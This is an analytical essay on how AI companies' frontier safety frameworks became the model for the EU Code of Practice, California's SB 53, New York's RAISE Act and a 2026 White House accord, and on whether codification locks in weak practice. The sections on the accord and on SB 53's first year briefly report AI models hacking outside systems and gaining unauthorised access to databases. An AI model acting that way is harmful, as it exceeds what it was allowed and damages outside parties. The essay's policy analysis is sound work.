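# How after-the-fact standards lock in whatever safety practices early AI developers already use

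## What is an after-the-fact standard, and when does it lock in a practice?

An after-the-fact standard is one that people write once products are in use, drawing on what the makers already do. Boilers, workplace chemicals, medical devices and banking have all had such standards. The method is appealing because the makers know the technology best and can certainly comply with a rule that describes their own habits. But early practice may be poor, and codification (writing it into a standard, code or law) may keep it in place after people have learned to do better.

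Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is a current case. The companies that build these models published their own safety policies first, and governments have since modeled public rules on them. In September 2026, for example, the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, and the accord left room for codifying them later. Whether such copying keeps weak safety practice in place depends partly on what "standard" and "keeping in place" mean.

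### Standards and the bodies that write them

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC (2004), a vocabulary guide issued jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the wording. Under this definition, a standard is a document that people have agreed on by consensus and that a recognised body has approved. It gives them rules, guidelines or characteristics to use repeatedly, and aims at the "optimum degree of order" in some setting. The definition does not mention safety, so a document can meet it in full and still give people little protection.

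A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". In the version ISO (1976) published, the phrase was part of the definition. Science can run ahead of practice, but people can't consolidate experience of something they haven't done yet, so the formal system's own description of its work leans somewhat towards after-the-fact standards.

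A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains standards by a set procedure. Electropedia's definition also requires that the body be recognised at national, regional or international level and that its standards be available to the public. Examples are ISO, CEN and CENELEC. The last two are European committees that often work together and have a large role in the European Union's rules for AI.

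Many standards emerge without a formal body choosing them, as TensorFlow and PyTorch, two software libraries for building AI systems, did over time (Cihon, 2019, *Standards for AI Governance*). *Multi-mode standardisation*, by Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, sorts the routes to a standard by what produces agreement. A committee can settle on one solution before anyone sells it, as with the ISO 9001 standard for quality management. Rival solutions can compete in the market, as the VHS and Betamax videocassettes did. A government can impose a solution, as France did with its units of measurement in the eighteenth century. Many important standards, including the shipping container and Ethernet, took more than one route. An after-the-fact safety standard typically does too, because a practice first spreads among companies and a committee or government then writes it down.

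Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "standard". *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, uses the ISO/IEC definition. It sets aside a wider one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which includes any rules, legally binding or not, by which expert bodies prescribe the quality of a practice. Roberts and Ziosi argue that the wider definition covers too many kinds of document to analyse at once. But their interviews with 50 AI standards experts show that informal documents are hard to exclude. Industry consortia and government institutes publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often serve the same purpose as formal standards, and interviewees gave this overlap as one reason why few companies had adopted the formal ones. A study of AI safety practice that looked only at ISO documents would miss most of what developers follow.

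### Before the practice or after it

The opposite of an after-the-fact standard is an anticipatory standard, which is written before the practice it governs is common. According to Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, formal standards bodies in computing could not keep up with new technology in the late 1980s, so they began to write standards ahead of it, hoping these would act as "change agents" and guide the market. Part of the motive was a fear that markets left to themselves might settle on inferior standards, so the concern that early practices will stick is decades older than the current debate about AI.

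The distinction between after-the-fact and anticipatory standards is separate from the one between formal standards and those that arise through use. A practice that has become standard through use may not be written down anywhere. An after-the-fact standard is a document that a body such as ISO, a trade association or a parliament later writes to record that practice. Formal standards can also be anticipatory.

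Standards often mix after-the-fact clauses with new requirements. A committee may copy nine clauses from what every company already does and add a tenth that none of them yet meets. It therefore makes sense to classify each clause separately, by checking how many of the companies already complied on the day the standard took effect. If nearly all of them did, the clause is after-the-fact, even if the committee described it as stricter than existing practice.

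### Why a safety standard is not like a railway gauge

Two railways with tracks of different widths cannot run each other's trains. Once most lines in a country share one width, the owners of a new line will choose it too, without being forced, because any other width would cut them off from the traffic. In the game theory that Wiegmann and colleagues summarise, the parties to a dispute over standards all prefer a common solution to none and disagree only over which it should be. Once they agree on one, none of them gains by switching to another alone.

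Safety standards rest on different incentives. Roberts and Ziosi class them with standards for physical externalities, which are harms that one party's conduct directly causes another, such as pollution. Suppose a test costs an AI developer $10 million a year, saves it $3 million in accidents of its own, and spares outsiders $20 million in harm. The test brings $23 million in total benefit for $10 million, but the developer that runs it loses $7 million. In general, if a practice costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to the company and *e* to everyone else, it is worthwhile whenever *b* + *e* > *c*, but a company that considers only its own finances adopts it only when *b* > *c*. Otherwise, law, liability or reputation has to make up the difference, *c* − *b*.

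Governments often get companies to follow a standard by referring to it in legislation, which turns a voluntary document into an obligation. Companies also have a reason to adopt a standard if it earns them a certificate they can show customers, and in some trades a few dominant buyers can force a standard on all their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that buyers could do this for AI, since general-purpose models sell into every sector and no small group of buyers has enough purchasing power. Cihon concluded in 2019 that market forces would not be enough to get standards adopted for fundamental research and other work far removed from any sale. Customers have almost no way to find out how carefully a laboratory tested a model it has not released, though they can find out whether a product works with their other software.

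This difference also matters for lock-in. An inferior railway gauge survives because it is costly for an owner to stop matching everyone else, an effect that economists have modelled at length. An AI developer faces no such cost if it tests more thoroughly than its rivals. As Roberts and Ziosi remark, AI is not like a rail gauge, and open-source models aside, there is relatively little need for one company's system to work with another's. Anyone who claims that a weak safety standard is locked in therefore needs to explain what else keeps it in force, such as a law that treats the minimum as sufficient, or competitors who save money by doing no more than the minimum.

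### What a frontier safety framework contains

In AI, the practices at issue are mostly those that companies describe in their frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

It starts with a set of capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for extra care if a model gained them. One threshold might be that a model can substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then needs tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff or outside experts may ask the model hard technical questions, set it long tasks, or compare how well people do with and without its help. The company also needs safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of how customers use the model, and security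 against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Finally, the company commits to what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. It might promise to hold back release until certain safeguards are working, or to stop training.

Each of these elements can be strong or weak independently of the others. A strict promise to halt gives little protection if models will do harm before they reach the threshold, and even a well-placed threshold doesn't help much if a dangerous model can easily pass the tests. Some frameworks also contain a comparison clause, which ties what a developer must do to what its competitors do, so that the company may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a similar model without one. Readers can therefore learn little about how much protection a framework gives by checking that it has all the expected headings.

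A framework is not a standard in the ISO/IEC sense, because a single company writes it, approves it and can rewrite it. But there are established ways for a framework to become a standard. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposed one in which developers would first agree on a list of precursory capabilities, the lesser abilities that come before the dangerous ones, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. International ISO and IEC committees could take on the same work. If the committees built on what the Forum had agreed, the result would be an after-the-fact standard first drafted by the leading developers.

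### Presumption of conformity and safe harbour

Legislators have two common ways to reward a company for following a particular standard without requiring it. One is presumption of conformity, a legal rule under which the authorities presume that anyone who follows a named standard is complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, states its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn them into technical specifications, which a joint committee of the two is drafting. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The full set of standards was still incomplete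 in January 2026. A company may prove its compliance in some other way, but then it has the extra work of making the case itself, and most lawyers would advise a client to follow the standards.

The other device is a safe harbour, which protects those who follow a given standard from liability or penalties, whereas a presumption of conformity affects what has to be proved. A standard might require tests for two dangers and omit a third, and a developer might run both tests faithfully before its model does harm by the omitted route. Under a presumption, a regulator with good evidence can still try to show that the developer broke the underlying law, but under a full safe harbour the developer escapes the penalty even if everyone now agrees that the standard was inadequate. The legislature's choice of device therefore affects a good deal how much harm a gap in the standard can do.

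### A test for lock-in

A practice is locked in, as the term is used here, when it persists because people adopted it first, even though they know of a better one and would choose that one if they were starting fresh. All three conditions must hold. This is narrower than the common use of "lock-in", which often covers anything old that people would like to see changed.

Suppose a standard requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities just before public release, and a critic says they should also test before their own staff start using the models. To show lock-in, the critic must first show that the better practice is known and feasible. If nobody has devised an early test that works at a bearable cost, the practice is missing because of ignorance or expense, not lock-in. And if researchers invented a method only last year, the standard can't have kept it out for the ten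 years before that.

The critic must also show that people would choose the better practice if they were starting afresh. For a railway gauge, the critic can imagine what the railways would choose, but this test doesn't work for safety, because a company that bears little of the harm might choose the weaker practice even when starting afresh. The critic should instead imagine what a rule-writer would choose if they had no existing standard to defend and counted the harm to outsiders as well as the company's costs.

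The last condition, that the existing standard is part of the reason developers have not adopted the better practice, is the hardest to establish. The standard need not be the only reason, but money, competition and inattention can keep a poor practice going even in an industry with no standards. The standard's effect would be easier to separate from these other causes if similar companies not covered by the standard adopted the better practice while covered companies did not, if practice changed soon after the standard was amended, or if records show that companies or regulators gave compliance with the old text as their reason for doing no more.

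A rule may last thirty years because it is right, so persistence alone doesn't show that a standard has locked in a practice. Even a standard that a committee tightens after twenty years may have locked in a bad practice for nineteen of them.

Few published warnings about AI standards come with evidence of this kind. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), for instance, argues that standards and certification cannot be fitted afterwards to an industry where corporate standards are already entrenched, and that delay risks "locking in systems that are opaque, incompatible, or exclusionary". This forecast may well be correct, but it doesn't name a better practice or give any sign that the entrenched one kept it out. The paper is also mainly concerned with whether systems can work together, where the pressure to match an existing standard is strongest, as with railway gauges, so its argument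 is hard to apply to safety testing.

### Four claims in one

The statement that after-the-fact standards lock in whatever safety practices early AI developers already use contains four claims:

1. The rules copy existing practice.
2. That practice is weak.
3. Those who practised first shape the rules.
4. The rules then resist improvement.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Rules may copy a practice that was already good, and codifying it then helps by imposing it on developers who lag behind. A fair test of whether a practice was weak is whether people at the time knew of a feasible one that would have protected outsiders better. A close resemblance between a government code and an earlier company policy shows only that the code copied the policy.

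The claim about who shapes the rules concerns incumbents, the companies already established in a field when its standards are written. They almost certainly have a say in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act gives industry a substantial role in shaping the technical standards and codes of practice that spell out its general requirements. Elsewhere an industry may run a self-regulatory organisation, a body that sets and polices rules for its own members, sometimes under state supervision. But influence is not the same as regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Regulators may consult incumbents because nobody else knows how the technology works. An incumbent that already pays for an expensive safety programme also has a motive to argue for strict rules, so that rivals that spend less must pay for one too.

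Resistance to improvement is a separate matter. A committee with no company representatives can write a standard that is nearly impossible to amend. Legislators can also tighten a rule but weaken its effect through grandfathering, which exempts existing products or practices from the new requirement. A weak practice is locked in only if the rules copied it and then help keep a better one out. Incumbents' influence may bring this about, but it can also happen without them. Officials in a hurry, for example, may copy a weak company policy simply because it is the only one published.

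## How did AI companies' own safety frameworks become the model for public rules?

When Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, neither the European Union nor any American state had a law on what developers must do with dangerous general-purpose models. In 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compared three state laws on such frameworks, and by then the EU had a code of practice that calls for the same kind of document. Governments adopted the format from companies in several steps, and at each step officials kept parts of the earlier version, dropped others and added new ones.

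### The first three frameworks

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it raised the risk of catastrophic misuse well beyond what search engines and textbooks allow, or if it showed early signs that it could act autonomously. Anthropic committed to testing for these abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind.

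OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Staff would score each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or lower.

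Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework describes "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Some of what these company documents described was therefore still only planned when governments began to take an interest in them. Rule-writers who work from a published policy may be copying practices that nobody has tried yet.

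People outside the companies also helped shape the format. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, with help on its policy. Two months before that policy appeared, seven companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing models and protecting their weights. In October 2023, before a summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. It also issued guidance that included "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the title of Anthropic's policy. The request came within weeks of Anthropic's policy, the first such framework, and before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published theirs.

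### From three companies to sixteen

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and commit the company not to develop or deploy a model if it could not.

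The commitments have the same structure as the three existing frameworks, but without the details. Most signatories had no such document, so the commitments made what a few developers already did an expectation for all of them. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe the pledges as high-level and lacking any specific guidance or oversight mechanism. Governments could contribute to the thresholds, but each company chose its own.

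### The European Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) points out that the Act is vague about how to do this. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but Soder and Prović explain that their process can take years. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, so the Commission needed a faster alternative.

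Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a Code of Practice over eleven months. More than 1,000 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed over four rounds, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at any time, though about 33 models were already above that threshold, according to Soder and Prović.

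A company that follows the chapter first writes a safety and security framework. Before a major release it then works through a cycle:

1. It identifies the risks of the model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.
2. It develops scenarios of how each harm could come about, and runs state-of-the-art tests.
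3. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. It compares the estimates with risk tiers that it defined beforehand.
5. If any risk is above the acceptable level, it adds safeguards and starts again.

For each model, the company also writes a report justifying its decision and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Soder and Prović find that the required European framework "mirrors" the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already written, but adds specifics such as risk thresholds set in advance. CSET judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. It cites assessments in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm, and almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. The two accounts are compatible because the framework takes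 its headings from the leading companies, but most developers weren't doing what those headings describe, and even the leaders did some of it loosely.

The chapter sets no safety limit, so each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. It must decide in advance, so it can't quietly accept more risk when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. But one developer might accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a million, and another one in ten thousand. Both would have to defend their figures to the AI Office, but the Code contains no figure that the Office could hold them to. The Code also calls for "state of the art" safeguards without naming them. Companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only in limited circumstances, so outsiders will struggle to compare them.

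The Code is voluntary, but following it carries a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", with less paperwork and more certainty than by other means. That certainty is valuable because fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for European standards and lets companies rely on a code until those exist, so CSET's use of that term for the Code is slightly too strong. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

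### California makes company promises binding

California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. The security firm ObjectSecurity notes that it would have required yearly independent audits and carried much higher penalties than the law that eventually replaced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked for rules grounded in evidence about where AI was heading. A working group of academics then produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommends a "trust but verify" approach to companies.

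The successor, Senate Bill 53, or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to cover a list of topics, among them:

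- how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and checks whether a model has reached them
- what safeguards it applies
- whether and how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased weights
- how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use

Most of the list resembles what was already in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The statute sets the topics companies must address but lets them decide the specifics. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can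 seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Lobbying caused some of the difference between the two bills. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill grew weaker after pressure from the technology industry. Earlier drafts also let the attorney general revise the law's definitions directly, while the final text only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the law's whistleblower protections, which now mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

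Both chambers of California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, but the governor vetoed it, and the state settled on a law much closer to what the companies were doing. This complicates the claim that rules copy company practice because nothing else is available. The vetoed bill never took effect, so there is no record to show whether it would have been better.

### New York and Illinois

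New York followed a similar path in less time. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

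Illinois has since passed its own law on frontier models, Senate Bill 315, and legislators in Michigan have proposed one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes an emerging consensus around "implementing and publishing safety frameworks". By this stage the states were copying each other at least as much as they were copying companies. An Illinois legislator who borrows California's text also adopts the outline of Anthropic's 2023 policy, perhaps without having read it.

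### The White House accord

The federal government took a different approach. A June 2026 executive order gave national security agencies up to 30 days to examine the models most capable of cyberattacks before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies could decline the review and that the agencies had no authority to block a release.

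A run of safety failures in the summer of 2026, including AI models hacking outside systems, led to an accord on 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI because, as the Associated Press explains, xAI is now part of SpaceX and Elon Musk signed for it.

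The one-page text describes four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. A company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the other three layers.

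This arrangement is closer to how a listed company oversees its accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an external auditor and an audit committee of the board. It has little in common with a frontier safety framework, as it includes no capability thresholds and no promise to stop if a model crosses one. Some of the individual steps were already company practice, but the overall design seems to draw more on corporate finance than on the 2023 policies.

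In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of controls, so the Free Press Journal overstates it by describing them as mandated. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding national-security agreements with companies at the US Treasury. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that he would strike both words from a real agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken it. The accord uses "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, so its firmest promise is that the incumbents will write more standards together. Martin also finds it less detailed than the voluntary commitments of 2023.

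The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the six companies agreed on a schedule with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the details. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

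These dates are easier to check than words like "believe" and "should", but they cover setting up the oversight mechanisms, not what those mechanisms must achieve. The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. According to the White House statement, quoted in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls will monitor models "around critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that the parties had not yet fully defined those areas. The statement sets no common minimum, so each company appears free to write its own. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

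Companies have also continued to make voluntary pledges. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. In that case, the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

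### What the rules copied and what they added

The table compares the four main texts element by element. "Copies" means that the leading companies already did something similar and the rule requires no more. "Selects" means that only some of them did it, and the rule extends it to others. "Adds" means that none of their published frameworks had it in that form. The labels are judgments about what the companies were doing when each text appeared, and a few could reasonably be different.

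| Element | EU Code, safety chapter (July 2025) | California SB 53 (September 2025) | New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Copies the use of capability tiers; adds a duty to define acceptable risk in advance | Copies: each company describes its own | Copies: as in California | None |
| Pre-release tests | Selects: state-of-the-art tests for four named risks | Copies: each company summarises its own assessments | Copies: as in California | Copies: monitoring in training and deployment, no named tests |
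| Security of weights | Selects: protection against insiders and non-state attackers | Copies: each company describes its own measures | Copies: as in California | None |
| Incident reports | Adds: reports to the AI Office | Adds: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Adds: 72 hours | None |
| Outside audit | Selects: independent evaluators in some cases | Copies: each company discloses its use of outside assessors | Copies: as in California | Selects: every signatory should use an external auditor |
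| Whistleblower protection | Selects: no retaliation, and staff learn of the company's policy | Adds: legal protection for some employees | None | None |

The laws added most where a company could not have acted alone. A developer can choose to report its accidents to a government, but only a government can set up an office to collect reports from every developer and penalise those that don't report. A developer can also promise not to punish employees who speak out, but the promise is stronger when a court will enforce it. The American states added almost nothing on technical matters, such as what to test for and how much danger is too much, which were also the matters officials knew least about and companies knew most about.

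Even the additions have gaps. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. Earlier versions of the European text had their own whistleblower provisions, but the final one relies on an existing EU directive. Soder and Prović think this directive probably wouldn't protect a company's employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The accord has no clause on incidents, though Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies in October to report them.

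Outside audits are the only area where the accord asks for more than the state laws. Anthropic had already said in 2024 that it would commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and other companies had let outside groups test particular models. If all six signatories hire real auditors, a practice that California's legislature tried and failed to require in 2024 will have spread by agreement. But the auditors will check only whether each company's controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are meant to do.

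### Publishing a framework and fixing its content

These texts use similar vocabulary but oblige companies to do different things. California and New York require a company to publish a framework and follow it. If a developer writes that before each release it will test whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and then skips the test, it has broken the law. But if it sets a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, and tests against it, it has probably complied. The law makes a company's promises binding but does not make them stronger. It may even lead companies to promise less, since fewer commitments leave them fewer ways to break the law.

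None of the four texts fixes the content of a company's safety framework by naming a test and a pass mark, the way a building code specifies the load a floor must bear. The EU Code goes part of the way, fixing the procedure and the list of dangers but not the level of safety. A company must cover loss of control in its framework even if it finds the subject far-fetched, and it must estimate how likely each harm is. The accord requires less, as it doesn't make companies publish their standards at all.

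One argument for California's approach is that officials who don't know which tests work might do harm by choosing one, while published frameworks let everyone see the options. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, regard SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Critics doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. The principles come from a particular governance scheme, so the low score partly reflects the choice of principles. But the analysis raises the right question of whether making companies describe their practices will do much about catastrophic risks if those practices are poor.

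SB 53 contains no thresholds, which also affects the charge that rules copy weak practice. If a statute contained Anthropic's 2023 thresholds, they would stay in force until legislators changed them. Under SB 53, a company can raise its standards at any time and is then legally bound by the new version. The American states have specified the format of safety frameworks and assumed that developers will fill it in. If anything from 2023 is becoming fixed there, it is more likely to be this division of labour than any particular test.

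### The first year of SB 53

The most detailed look at how the law is working is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Published in November 2026, it sets out what California had learned and what it still had to decide. The paper describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may expose society to serious harm if they wait. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma because companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

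Some of the dangers that California's law was meant to address occurred during its first year. Models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They also consider the laws in New York and Illinois to be inspired by California's, so its weaknesses now matter outside the state too.

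Most of the unfinished work the study lists is on the "verify" side of the bargain. The state needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. It has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has no adequate answer yet to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces its successors. The study thus finds that the state already trusts the companies but still has to build the means to check on them. This is a serious weakness in a law that lets companies decide what their safety practices contain.

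The study also predicts that California's initial choices, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, will "ground how California manages risks for years to come". Its writers know the law well, but the law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether those choices will last. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 working group behind "trust but verify" and has since moved to Anthropic. Another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Because the writers aim to help the approach succeed, their admission that verification is lagging carries more weight than their general approval.

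On 18 November 2026, California released proposals for mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as the next steps from SB 53. They include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the legislature adopts them, California will for the first time dictate some of frontier developers' safety measures, instead of asking developers to write their own and follow them.

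## How strong were the practices that the rules took over?

California's law requires a company to follow the safety framework it wrote, so the law can protect people only about as well as the framework does. Several groups have rated these frameworks. Most of the raters took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have spent decades guarding against rare disasters.

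### What established risk management involves

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and related safety standards describe much the same cycle as the European Code of Practice. An organisation looks for hazards, including ones nobody has listed before, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is below a level it chose beforehand. High-risk industries also have people outside the project, such as auditors or an oversight board, check the work.

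The aviation industry tolerates less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives this as roughly one in 114,000 years of operation by a single aircraft.

The same reasoning could in principle apply to an AI model. Suppose 200 people a year try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and without safeguards the model would give each of them an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That makes 0.02 additional attacks a year. Safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts would cut that to 0.001, or one attack per thousand years. If the company will tolerate at most one attack per ten thousand years, it can't release the model yet, because the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the attempts.

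This test requires a stated tolerance and a rough estimate of how many people will try, and frontier developers have neither. Without a stated tolerance, a company can't fail the test. Developers could set a tolerance simply by deciding on one, but finding out whether 200 people will try or 20,000 needs research.

### How outsiders have rated the frameworks

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them against set limits, reducing them, and governance. A score of 0% meant a framework did not mention the subject, and 100% meant it met the highest possible standard. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company reached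 50% in any area.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven researchers grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, whistleblowing, information sharing and harm that products have already done. The researchers used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and graded on an absolute scale, so every company could have earned an A.

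| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | not rated | not rated |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not rated | not rated |
| Amazon | 18% | not rated | not rated |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
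| NVIDIA | 16% | not rated | not rated |
| Magic | 11% | not rated | not rated |
| Naver | 10% | not rated | not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | not rated | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | not rated | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | not rated | F | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F | F |

The last four companies in the table had no published framework. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai avoided an F partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

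The two ratings agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that even they do poorly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index took its framework indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI, and only the grading was separate. The order below the top two is less certain. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the index reverses them. Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for written commitments, and they found that Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third.

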